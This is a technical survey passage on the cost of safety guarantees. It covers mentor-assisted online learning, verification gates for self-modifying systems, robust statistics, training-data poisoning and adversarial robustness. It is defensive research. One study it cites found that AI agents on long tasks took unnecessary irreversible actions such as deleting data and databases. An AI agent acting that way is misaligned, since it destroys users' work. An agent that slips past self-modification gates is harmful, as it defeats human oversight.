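In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) measure how many times an agent has to ask a mentor for help to avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's test results, and either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in every round, and regret is the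 mentor's probability minus the agent's. The agent sees the mentor's answers but never the payoffs.

This is much stricter than ordinary regret. Suppose the agent makes 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The average added risk is only 0.001% per round, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe in every round is about 0.004%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as runs get longer.

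They assume that the mentor's answer for one input is nearly as safe for a similar one. Using it instead of the right answer changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between the inputs. Even so, they prove that if the number of requests grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the worst-case regret approaches 1. The agent then almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

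To see why, suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, with L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 requests. Divide the range into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, while the risk of the other rises from zero at the edges to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. The safe action varies independently from section to section, so the agent learns nothing about the other sections from an answer in one. It can learn about at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000. It chooses the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

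The argument needs the mentor's policy to get more complicated as the run gets longer. If the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, the total regret and the share of rounds with requests can both approach zero. Plaut and colleagues proved this for two actions under either of these conditions, and then extended it to any finite number of actions:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner that sees the right action after every round.
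- The class has a finite VC dimension, and no adversary can concentrate the inputs on a few points. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy for every possible pattern of actions.

For example, rules of the form "treat if the reading is above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff treats the lower of two readings but not the higher. In the construction with 10,000 sections, the VC dimension is 10,000.

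The algorithm weights the candidate policies and lowers the weight of those that disagree with the mentor. It queries the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has not recommended for any similar earlier input. The weights limit the number of mistakes, and the second kind of query limits the harm from each one.

For inputs with n features, the number of requests for help over T rounds is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), and the regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to logarithmic and other factors. Ignoring those factors, an agent with one feature and a million rounds asks for help in 10% of rounds and has a regret of about 0.01. With ten features and the same number of rounds, it asks in 72% of rounds and has a regret of about 0.52. Reducing requests to 1% of rounds in the ten-feature case would take about 10⁸⁴ rounds. These are upper bounds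 for one algorithm, so another method might need much less help.

An agent usually has to do a task as well as avoid catastrophe. In their 2025 follow-up, Plaut and colleagues consider an agent that must earn reward in an environment where some actions are irreversible and there are no resets. They compare its reward with the mentor's in a separate run from the same starting point, so an agent that falls into a trap keeps losing reward relative to the mentor.

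The older guarantee is enough because the agent never sees payoffs, so the guarantee covers every definition of catastrophe that meets the similarity condition. The proof applies it to the probabilities of moving between states to show that the states the agent visits stay close to those the mentor would visit. If the total regret for catastrophe is at most R, the agent's expected reward is at most (T + 1)R below the mentor's.

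Under similar conditions on the mentor's policy, lost reward and requests for help are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of features. Over a million rounds, that is about 32,000 requests with one feature and 530,000 with ten. The agent must also measure exactly how unfamiliar each state is, which is an unsolved problem in practice. Plaut and colleagues suggest that collecting examples in advance could greatly reduce the need for help.

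Because the benchmark is the mentor, this regret does not include any reward lost through the mentor's own shortcomings.

### Endless self-modification with a finite risk

A system that keeps modifying itself repeatedly takes irreversible risks. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (March 2026) asks whether a gate can accept an endless series of safe changes while keeping the total risk finite. At step n, let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change, and uₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. The goal is for the sum of the δₙ to be finite and the sum of the uₙ to be infinite.

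Suppose the gate is a classifier that sees certain features of each change. The main assumption is that safe and unsafe changes overlap, so that any set of features that has a positive probability among safe changes also has one among unsafe changes. Then

uₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where β = 1 − 1/α for a chosen α > 1, and C depends on how much the two distributions differ. To prove this, Scrivens writes uₙ as an average over unsafe changes, with each set of features weighted by how much more common it is among safe ones. Hölder's inequality then splits this average into a constant and a power of δₙ.

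The theorem assumes a risk schedule of δₙ ≤ c/nᵖ with p > 1, so the δₙ have a finite sum. If the distributions are similar enough that C is finite for some α above p/(p − 1), the uₙ have a finite sum too. For example, suppose the features follow two normal distributions one standard deviation apart and δₙ = 1/n². Then α = 3 gives uₙ ≤ 2.72/n^(4/3). Even if the system proposed a safe change at every step forever, the gate would accept fewer than 10 of them on average.

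The result does not cover every schedule with a finite total risk. If δₙ shrinks more slowly, for instance as 1/(n ln² n), the bounds on uₙ sum to infinity, and Scrivens notes that the best classifier may then allow endless change while keeping the total risk finite.

Scrivens also calculates the exact limit for finite runs. With a million steps, a total risk of 1 and the same two normal distributions, the uₙ add up to at most 87. A verifier that accepts half of all safe changes would reach 500,000. The classifier's limit depends heavily on how well the features separate safe changes from unsafe ones. By the same formula, it is about 40,000 if the distributions are three standard deviations apart and 600,000 if they are five apart. In three control systems, Scrivens measured separations below 0.1, which give a limit of less than 2.

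A sound verifier accepts only changes that it can prove safe, so δₙ is 0. The inequality does not force uₙ to 0 as well, because its overlap assumption fails. In Scrivens's example, a controller keeps its vehicle at least a distance m from every obstacle in a set of test scenarios, and changing its parameters by one unit moves the path by at most L. Any change smaller than m/L is therefore safe in those scenarios. The gate accepts exactly these changes, so it accepts many safe changes and no unsafe ones. A classifier that measured the size of the change could apply the same cutoff, so the result depends on the information the gate uses.

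A system that stays within one such region can change only so much, however many updates the gate accepts. To go further, the developer has to verify a new starting point. In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, Scrivens (2026) moved through 42 successive starting points while fine-tuning a 7.6-billion-parameter language model, and detected no safety violations in 200 steps. But the value of L was an estimate, and the experiment did not test whether the definition of safety was adequate.

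### What could tell the buttons apart?

A learner can sometimes rely on similarity to familiar cases instead of a mentor. Liaw and Plaut assume that the existing policy works well on familiar inputs and that its reward changes only gradually as inputs become less familiar. Their learner commits only within a trusted region and abstains where the evidence shows harm. If the inputs come from a fixed distribution, its average regret approaches zero, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of features.

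This fails if every input is unfamiliar. Suppose there are 1,000 inputs, each 1,000 units from the familiar case, and the reward can change by 1 per unit of distance. Committing might either earn 1 or lose 999 on every input. A learner that commits once risks losing 999, while one that never commits may miss out on 1 per input, or 1,000 in total.

A test or simulation helps if its results depend on which button is bad. With a test that is right 99% of the time, the learner finds the reward with probability 99% by pressing the recommended button. By the formula for two-instance arguments, no learner that uses one such test and always presses a button can reduce the chance of disaster below 1% in both cases. Following the majority of three independent tests would cut it to about 0.03%. Running the same simulator three times might not help at all, because a wrong assumption about the button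 would affect every run.

Designers can also make mistakes reversible, for example by backing up files before an agent edits them. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined AI agents on long tasks, including software engineering and computer use. It classed 75% of their unsafe actions as irreversible, and the most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. Almost all of the unsafe actions were unnecessary for the task, so the agents could have avoided them without performing worse.

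## What does protection against corrupted data cost in statistics?

Even with plenty of data, a learner can reach wrong conclusions because some of the data is false. A sensor may fail, a clerk may misplace a decimal point, or an attacker may insert fake records. The statistician Peter Huber proposed the standard model of this problem in 1964. In his model, each observation comes from the distribution of interest with probability 1 − ε and from an arbitrary distribution with probability ε. The safety guarantee is a limit on the error of an estimate that holds whatever the second distribution is.

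Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, point out that in robust statistics the data are corrupted before the statistician makes a decision. When a robot meets slippery floors after training, or a classifier receives altered inputs, the change comes after the decision.

### Efficiency and breakdown

An estimator's breakdown point is the smallest share of corrupted data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. A single bad value can do this to the mean, but moving the median arbitrarily far requires corrupting half the data. In large, clean samples from a normal distribution, however, the median's variance is π/2 times the mean's. This gives the median an efficiency of 2/π, or about 64%, so it needs about 157 observations to match the accuracy of a mean of 100.

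Huber's estimator treats observations near the centre as the mean does, but caps the influence of any observation more than c standard deviations away. At the usual setting, c = 1.345, its efficiency is 95%. The estimator's breakdown point is still one half if the standard deviation of the noise is known, so a high breakdown point does not require low efficiency here. The choice of c instead affects how much error a moderate amount of contamination can cause. The table gives the largest possible bias, in standard deviations, when 10% of a very large sample is corrupted.

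| Estimator | Efficiency on clean normal data | Largest bias at 10% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 100% | unlimited |
| Huber, c = 2 | 99% | 0.23 |
| Huber, c = 1.345 | 95% | 0.18 |
| Median | 64% | 0.14 |

Rudolf Beran showed in 1977 that an estimator can be fully efficient in large samples and still resist outliers. It chooses the model distribution closest to the data in Hellinger distance, a measure of how much two distributions differ. If the data are normal, the estimator works as well as the mean. Distant outliers barely affect it, because no normal curve fits both them and the rest of the data. In this problem, they determine the estimate only when they outnumber the genuine observations. Full efficiency requires a smooth model that contains the true distribution. With continuous data, the statistician must also estimate a density first, which is difficult in many dimensions.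 Any such fully efficient estimator responds to very slight contamination much as the mean does, so its worst bias grows more than proportionally with ε when ε is small.

In regression, a single extreme value in the explanatory variables can make Huber's method fail. Victor Yohai's MM-estimators, introduced in 1987, avoid this by starting from a very robust but inefficient fit and refining it with a more efficient method. They have a breakdown point of one half and, at a common setting, 95% efficiency when errors are normal and there are many observations per coefficient. Settings with higher efficiency again allow more bias.

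The loss of efficiency therefore comes partly from the choice of method. In *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026) found the exact tradeoff between robustness and efficiency for one large family of methods. Like Beran's, these methods choose the model closest to the data, and their distance measures include most earlier ones as special or limiting cases. Two numbers and a function specify each measure. For given values of the two numbers, they found the function with the lowest worst-case variance among those that guarantee a chosen breakdown point. The best function depends on that breakdown point, but not on the statistical model or the type of contamination. The result applies to large samples from smooth models that contain the true distribution, and it sets no limit on methods outside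 the family.

### The error that remains

No method can reduce the 0.14 in the last row of the table because, as in Han's example, corruption can make two different means indistinguishable in samples of any size. Suppose the true mean is either 0 or d, and clean observations have density p₀ in the first case and p₁ in the second. Choose d so that the total variation distance between the two is ε/(1 − ε). In the first case, let the corrupted observations fall where p₁ exceeds p₀, in proportion to the excess. In the second, let them fall where p₀ exceeds p₁. The data then have the same density in both cases,

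(1 − ε) × max(p₀, p₁).

Any estimate is therefore at least d/2 away from one of the two means. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, d/2 is about 1.25ε when ε is small, and 0.14 when ε is 10%.

Even without contamination, estimating p means from n observations has an expected squared error of order p/n. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, combined the two limits. They proved that the best possible squared error is of order

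(p/n) ∨ ε²,

where ∨ means the larger of the two. Tukey's median achieves this when ε is below one fifth. It is the point for which every flat cut through it leaves as many observations as possible on the emptier side.

With p = 10 and n = 10,000, the sampling term p/n is 0.001. If 1% of the data are corrupted, the corruption term ε² is 0.0001, so corruption adds little to the error. The two terms are equal when about 3% of the data, or 316 observations, are corrupted. At 10%, ε² is 0.01, ten times the sampling term. Collecting a million observations would cut the sampling term to 0.00001, but the error would stay at about 0.01.

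The ε² term, which does not shrink as the sample grows, comes from the corruption itself, so it is not part of the alignment tax. The same corruption can make the unprotected mean's error arbitrarily large. On clean data, Tukey's median has an error of order p/n, the same as the mean up to a constant factor.

A poor choice of method can increase the error from contamination. Taking the median of each coordinate separately gives a squared error of order p × (1/n ∨ ε²), which is 0.1 instead of 0.01 in the example with 10% contamination.

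The ε² term in the squared error also depends on what the statistician knows about the clean data. If the data have bounded variance but may not be normal, the error is of order √ε instead of ε. With 1% contamination, the squared error is then of order 0.01 instead of 0.0001. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) notes that this increase is inherent. A clean distribution with a variance of about 1 can have a share ε of its values at a distance of 1/√ε, which moves its mean by √ε, and the statistician cannot tell whether those values are real or corrupted. *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) observes that in most such problems the error splits into a clean term and a contamination term, but in the model it studies, the contamination term also grows with the dimension.

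### Guarantees that do cost something on clean data

Statisticians often want to report how accurate an estimate is. They can compute the median without knowing ε, but its error depends on ε, which the data cannot reveal because corrupted data may look clean. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (Luo and Gao, 2024) studies intervals that must contain the true mean with a stated probability whenever at most 5% of the data are corrupted. It proves that the length of such an interval must be at least of order 1/√(log n), even when the data are clean, whereas the ordinary interval has length of order 1/√n.

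Suppose the data are clean and their mean is 0. The statistician must still consider that the true mean might be slightly higher and that corrupted observations are hiding the difference. Corruption can hide it everywhere except far out in the right tail, where the higher mean would produce too many large values. If the difference is small enough, even a very large sample will probably show no sign of this excess.

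For a million clean observations, an ordinary 95% interval is about 0.004 wide. With 5% contamination, true means of 0.013 and −0.013 could produce almost the same data, so an interval that allows for contamination must include both values at least two-thirds of the time, and is then at least 0.026 wide. With 100 million observations, the ordinary interval shrinks to 0.0004, but the same calculation gives a minimum width of 0.021 for one that allows for contamination. This extra width is an alignment tax that applies even when no data are corrupted. It is a learning cost, since the width eventually approaches zero, but narrowing the interval takes exponentially more data.

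Restricting the adversary reduces this loss. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) assumes that corruption can shift the means of some observations but leaves their Gaussian measurement noise unchanged. The interval then shrinks as a power of n, though more slowly than if ε were known. If the size of the noise is also unknown, the interval's length is at least of order n^(−1/8). At that rate, halving the length takes 256 times as much data, rather than the usual four.

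Testing a hypothesis can also require more data when some of it may be corrupted. Suppose a statistician wants to know whether p means are all zero or lie at least some fixed distance from zero. With clean data, on the order of √p observations are enough. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that if a small fixed share of the data may be corrupted when the means are not zero, every test needs on the order of p observations. For p = 10,000, that is 10,000 observations instead of 100, ignoring constants. A statistician who wants the guarantee must collect the extra data even if no corruption occurs.

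### Near one half, and with many parameters

If attackers control half of the data, they can fabricate a second set of observations that looks as plausible as the genuine one. For example, if half the observations cluster around 0 and the other half around 100, either cluster could be the real one. When attackers control more than half, a method can at best return a list of candidate answers.

Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, worked out what happens just below this limit. They let an adversary inspect all n observations and replace a share ε of them. For noise with variance 1, the best squared error is of order

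p/(n(1 − 2ε)) ∨ ε² log(e/(1 − 2ε)).

In effect, each corrupted observation cancels out a genuine one, which leaves n(1 − 2ε) useful observations. With p = 10, n = 10,000 and 49% corruption, 200 remain, so the sampling term rises from 0.001 to 0.05. The second term is about 1.2 at 49% corruption, compared with 0.012 at 10%. It grows without bound as the corrupted fraction approaches one half, but only logarithmically.

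Some methods fail much earlier when there are many parameters. Donoho and Montanari (2015), in *Variance Breakdown of Huber (M)-estimators*, analysed Huber's method in a regression with m observations per coefficient, corrupted errors and normally distributed explanatory variables. If the method is tuned as well as possible, its worst-case variance is

1/(I − 1/m),

where I is the least information that one observation can provide at that level of contamination. Clean normal data have I = 1, so the variance is 2 when m = 2. At 5% contamination it is 3.38. At about 19.24%, I falls to one half and the variance becomes infinite. With five observations per coefficient, the variance at that level of contamination is only about 3.3.

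Donoho and Montanari also simulated a regression with 250 coefficients and 500 observations. With 5% contamination, the standard error stayed below 1.9 however large the outliers were. With 18.75%, it rose from 2.0 to 37.9 as outlier size increased from 2 to 100. The formula covers only Huber's method, so the early breakdown may be specific to that method.

### What fast algorithms can achieve

Nobody knows how to compute Tukey's median quickly in many dimensions. Until 2016, the known fast methods guaranteed only an error of order ε√p. With ε = 1% contamination and p = 10,000 dimensions, that error is of order 1, whereas the best possible error is of order 0.01.

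*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gave an algorithm whose error no longer depends on the dimension. Outliers that move the mean a long way also increase the variance in some direction, so the algorithm looks for such a direction, filters out suspicious points and repeats. Its error is of order ε√(log(1/ε)), or about 0.02 in the example.

Diakonikolas and colleagues gave evidence that fast algorithms cannot remove the last factor, √(log(1/ε)). Their proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which can query approximate averages of functions of the data but cannot look at individual observations. In their construction, the data are normally distributed in every direction except one, and even in that direction the averages of low powers match those of a normal distribution. The exceptional direction could be any of exponentially many nearly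 perpendicular ones, and each query rules out very few of them. Any algorithm of this type that improves on √(log(1/ε)) by more than a constant power of the logarithm therefore needs more than polynomially many queries, or answers too precise to get from polynomially many samples.

Most known methods for these problems fit this description, but the proof does not cover every possible algorithm. Gaussian elimination, for example, quickly solves some noise-free problems that are hard for statistical-query algorithms. The bound also assumes an adversary that can both remove good data and add bad data. In Huber's model, where the adversary can only add data, *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) gives a fast algorithm with an error of order ε, so the extra factor in that model came from the methods used.

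Even in Huber's model, the known fast algorithms also sometimes need more data than exhaustive search to handle corruption. Suppose at most k of the p means differ from zero. With clean data, a fast algorithm needs about k log p observations. Exhaustive search can handle corruption with about the same number, but the known fast algorithms need about k² log p. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that statistical-query algorithms need nearly k² observations to avoid an enormous running time. For k = 100, the known fast algorithms therefore need about 100 times as much data when it may be corrupted as when it is clean, ignoring constants.

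*Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) extends Luo and Gao's result to many dimensions, where the confidence problem also becomes harder. It proves that a statistical-query algorithm that guarantees a region of width 1/√m needs either exponentially many queries or a number of samples that grows like p raised to a multiple of m. The paper's own algorithm has a similar running time. Estimating the mean without reporting the estimate's accuracy avoids both this computational barrier and the loss on clean data.

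### Do these bounds limit large AI models?

*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani et al., 2022) argues that large models can't be secured without a substantial loss of accuracy. Developers train these models on text from huge numbers of users, some of them malicious. Training repeatedly averages vectors that describe how each user's data would change the model's parameters. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that if this averaging can't be made secure, neither can the training.

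The theorem concerns N users, of whom f are malicious. Honest users' vectors can lie anywhere within distance Δ of zero. Suppose N − f users report −Δ in some direction and f users report +Δ. If the smaller group is malicious, the honest average is −Δ. If the smaller group is honest and f members of the larger group are malicious, the honest average is higher by 2fΔ/(N − f). An algorithm receives the same reports in both cases, so in one of them its error is at least half that difference, or fΔ/(N − f).

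El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a model with 10¹² parameters and one malicious user in 1,000. They take Δ, the largest possible length of an honest vector, to be about the square root of the number of parameters, or a million. The squared error is then about a million, so the error is about 1,000, or 0.1% of Δ. An error of that size could still matter if the model's behaviour is very sensitive to changes in the direction of the error, but the theorem does not measure behaviour.

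The theorem also does not show that security requires a large loss of accuracy. The plain average has no error when everyone is honest. If all vectors lie within Δ of zero, f malicious users can move it by at most 2fΔ/N, which is less than twice the theorem's lower bound. Protection can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a factor of about two. A method that achieved the lower bound exactly would have a small alignment tax. In the two-group example, it would have to discount the smaller group even if all its members were honest, causing an error of about fΔ/N.

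The bound is this large because it allows honest users to differ in any way. In the hard case, one in every 1,000 honest users share the same extreme position, opposite to everyone else's. If honest vectors instead had a variance of at most 1 in every direction, their typical length could still be a million, but with enough users the error would be of order √ε, or about 0.03. El-Mhamdi and colleagues have good reasons to think that users' data vary widely, since people write differently and disagree about facts, but whether the data vary in this particular way is an empirical question. They also note that secure learning is possible if most users are honest and each provides enough data from the same distribution.

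The lower bound for estimating averages also may not apply to language models. Estimating an average is a special case of machine learning, so the theorem rules out a method that guarantees a smaller error on every learning task with corrupted data, but a particular task, such as training a language model, may still be easier.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues also discuss differential privacy, a guarantee that removing one user's data barely changes the trained model. This guarantee lowers accuracy even with no attacker, so the loss is a true alignment tax. With d parameters and N users, the squared error of a private average is in the worst case at least of order dΔ²/N², times a factor that depends on the strength of the guarantee, divided by (log 2d)⁴. With 10¹² parameters and a billion users, d/N² is one millionth, and this ratio falls as more users contribute.

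A developer can also reduce the share of malicious users, for instance by certifying who provides the data, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend. Cutting that share from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 lowers their bound on the squared error by a factor of about 100.

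## Must a classifier that resists small input changes be less accurate?

An attacker who cannot tamper with the training data may still be able to change the inputs afterwards. For example, an attacker can make an image classifier label a photograph of a cat as a dog by adding a pattern too faint for a person to notice. A classifier's standard accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs it labels correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after an attacker makes the worst allowed change, usually a shift of at most ε in each pixel. The safety guarantee is a minimum robust accuracy, and the alignment tax is the standard accuracy lost in reaching it.

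Engineers usually raise robust accuracy by adversarial training. At each step, they find the change that most misleads the current model, then train the model on the changed input with its original label. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When each pixel could shift by up to 8/255 of its range, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0% to 42% but lowered standard accuracy from 92% to 80%. They also proved that such a loss can be unavoidable.

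### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In their construction, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the d other features equals ηy plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. One of these d features alone is almost useless for predicting the label, but their average can predict it well. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. With p = 0.95, the first feature alone matches the label 95% of the time.

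An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of each weak feature from ηy to −ηy, so the weak features look exactly as they would if the label were reversed. The shift is far too small to change the sign of the first feature.

Let A be the classifier's error rate on unmodified inputs whose first feature is right, and B its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong. If its standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then pA + (1 − p)B ≤ δ.

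After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks like an unmodified input with the opposite label and a wrong first feature. The classifier gives the true label only if it would have made a mistake on that other input, which happens at rate B. In the same way, it gives the true label at rate A when the first feature is wrong. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

pB + (1 − p)A ≤ (p/(1 − p)) × ((1 − p)B + pA) ≤ δp/(1 − p),

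where the first inequality holds because p is at least one half.

With p = 0.95, the cap on robust accuracy is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% standard accuracy and 95% robust accuracy. Guaranteeing 95% robust accuracy therefore lowers standard accuracy by almost five percentage points in this example. More data or a larger model can't avoid this loss, because an attacked input from one class is identical to an ordinary input from the other.

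The attack must be strong enough to make one class look like the other. If the attacker can shift each feature by only a quarter of η, the average of the weak features still gives the right label 98.8% of the time.

### Inputs near the boundary

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error into two parts:

robust error = standard error + boundary error.

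The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not prove a trade-off. A trade-off arises if an accurate classifier has to draw its boundary close to many inputs.

In Zhang and colleagues' extreme example, inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches every ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no errors without an attack, but the attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier has a lower error rate under attack.

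*A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification* (Bahmani, 2025) gives a more general bound. If a model predicts a number and its loss is half the squared error, its average losses with and without an attack add up to at least one sixth of the mean squared change that the attacker can cause in its predictions. If that mean is 36, the two losses add up to at least 6. For classification, the corresponding quantity is the share of inputs near the decision boundary. A robust model must therefore be less accurate if every nearly optimal predictor changes sharply around many inputs. Whether this is so depends on the data, and Bahmani warns against generalizing from simple models.

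The question has an exact answer in one simple model. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) considers two classes with normal distributions centred at μ and −μ, and an attacker who can move an input by a total distance of up to ε. It proves that the best robust classifier is the one that would be best without an attacker if both centres were ε closer to zero.

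If the classes are equally common, the best boundary is halfway between the centres whatever ε is. The same classifier then has both the highest standard accuracy and the highest robust accuracy, so robustness requires no loss of standard accuracy. With centres at 1 and −1, noise with a standard deviation of 1 and ε = 0.5, its standard accuracy is 84% and its robust accuracy is 69%. The attacker lowers its accuracy by 15 percentage points, but a less robust classifier would be no more accurate on unaltered inputs.

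If one class makes up only 20% of the data, the boundary has to move to maximize accuracy under attack. The classifier with the highest standard accuracy gets 88.8% without an attack and 79.2% under attack. The one with the highest robust accuracy gets 86.3% without an attack and 81.4% under attack. Because the attack weakens the evidence in each input, the robust classifier relies more on how common each class is and predicts the rare class less often. On unmodified inputs, it recognizes 35% of the rare class, compared with 62% for the other classifier.

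Robustness can also reduce standard accuracy when classes are balanced, if the attacker can shift every feature separately. The best robust linear classifier then ignores every feature whose mean is within ε of zero, even if many such features together would improve its standard accuracy. It ignores the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' construction for this reason.

### Are natural images like this?

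Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a classifier can resist small input changes without being less accurate. They measured the distance between images from different classes as the largest difference in any pixel. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, while the usual attack radius is 0.031. In all four datasets they examined, the smallest distance between classes was at least three times the usual attack radius, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images.

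They also proved that if the classes are always at least 2r apart, assigning each input to the nearest class gives perfect accuracy, both on unmodified inputs and on inputs changed by less than r. An unmodified input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After a change of less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from any other, so its label stays the same.

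This shows that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the measured images, but the same test can be misleading about the whole population they come from. If someone draws 60,000 examples from Tsipras and colleagues' construction with 10,000 weak features, any two will almost certainly differ by a large amount in at least one noisy feature. The closest pair from different classes will therefore be more than 4 apart, about 70 times the attack radius of 0.06. These examples easily pass the separation test, yet by the theorem no classifier is both highly accurate and robust on new examples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution.

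Human vision is better evidence. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that researchers usually choose changes too small for people to notice, so people are already accurate and robust classifiers. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, perhaps because machines use fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, a machine that had to give up those patterns could lose its advantage. Human vision therefore makes a large unavoidable loss of accuracy implausible for ordinary photographs, but does not rule out a loss of a few percentage points.

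### When the data are too few

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network had enough capacity to be robust on the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Under attack, it correctly labelled 93% of those images, but only 44% of new ones.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that this kind of failure can be unavoidable when data are scarce. In its model, the two classes have normal distributions with opposite centres, and a single labelled example is enough to reach 99% standard accuracy. For an attack of fixed size, every learning algorithm needs on the order of √d examples to be robust, up to a logarithmic factor, where d is the number of features. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 examples instead of one, ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor. With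 too few examples, the expected robust error is about one half.

A learner can get a little information from one noisy example about how each feature differs between the classes. Across thousands of features, this is enough to classify an unmodified input. But an attacker can cancel this evidence by shifting each feature enough to outweigh what the learner knows about it. With more examples, the learner knows more about each feature, until the attacker can no longer cancel all the evidence. Resisting the attacker therefore takes more training examples than classifying unmodified inputs.

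If the data is slightly different, the need for extra examples can depend on the type of classifier. In Schmidt and colleagues' second model, every feature is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each feature to the nearer of the two values removes the attacker's changes and needs only one example. Images of handwritten digits are almost entirely black and white, and adding a rounding step greatly reduced the data needed for robustness on them.

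Schmidt and colleagues studied how much data robust accuracy needs. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that limited data can also cause robust training to lower standard accuracy, even when a perfect predictor exists. Suppose an output depends on two features with true weights of 1 and 0, and the training data contain no information about either. A learner that chooses the smallest weights consistent with its data sets both to 0. Now add one correctly labelled example in which both features equal 1, so the output is 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. If the features have mean 0 and variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75, because choosing the smallest weights gives the second feature a weight of 0.5 when its true weight is 0.

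Unlabelled inputs can correct this, because they show how much each feature varies. The learner can fit the new example while keeping its predictions on typical inputs as close as possible to the original model's. This gives weights of 10/11 and 1/11 and an error of only 0.09. Robust self-training applies the same idea. A standard model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model is trained robustly on these and the original data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, the second model's standard error is never higher than the first's, and attacks do not increase the second model's error.

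Neural networks on CIFAR-10 got part of this benefit from 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training method | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard, with unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The extra images reduced the loss of standard accuracy from 7.9 percentage points to 4.6, where each loss compares methods trained on the same data. Against an attacker who rotates and shifts the picture instead of altering pixels, robust training raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

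More labelled data does not always narrow the gap. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it shrank on CIFAR-10 as the training set grew, whereas Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped standard accuracy on small sets of handwritten digits and hurt it on large ones. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proves that both patterns can occur. In its model, each feature has a mean of μ or −μ, depending on the class. If ε is less than μ, the gap first grows, because the standard learner needs fewer examples to learn the signal, and then shrinks to zero. With noise ten times as large as μ and ε at 90% of μ, the gap keeps growing up to at least 460 examples. If ε is greater than μ, the attacker can hide the signal completely, so more data helps only the standard learner and the gap keeps widening towards a fixed limit. Chen and colleagues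 measured the gap with a linear loss, so these figures do not translate directly into error rates.

### Larger models and harder searches

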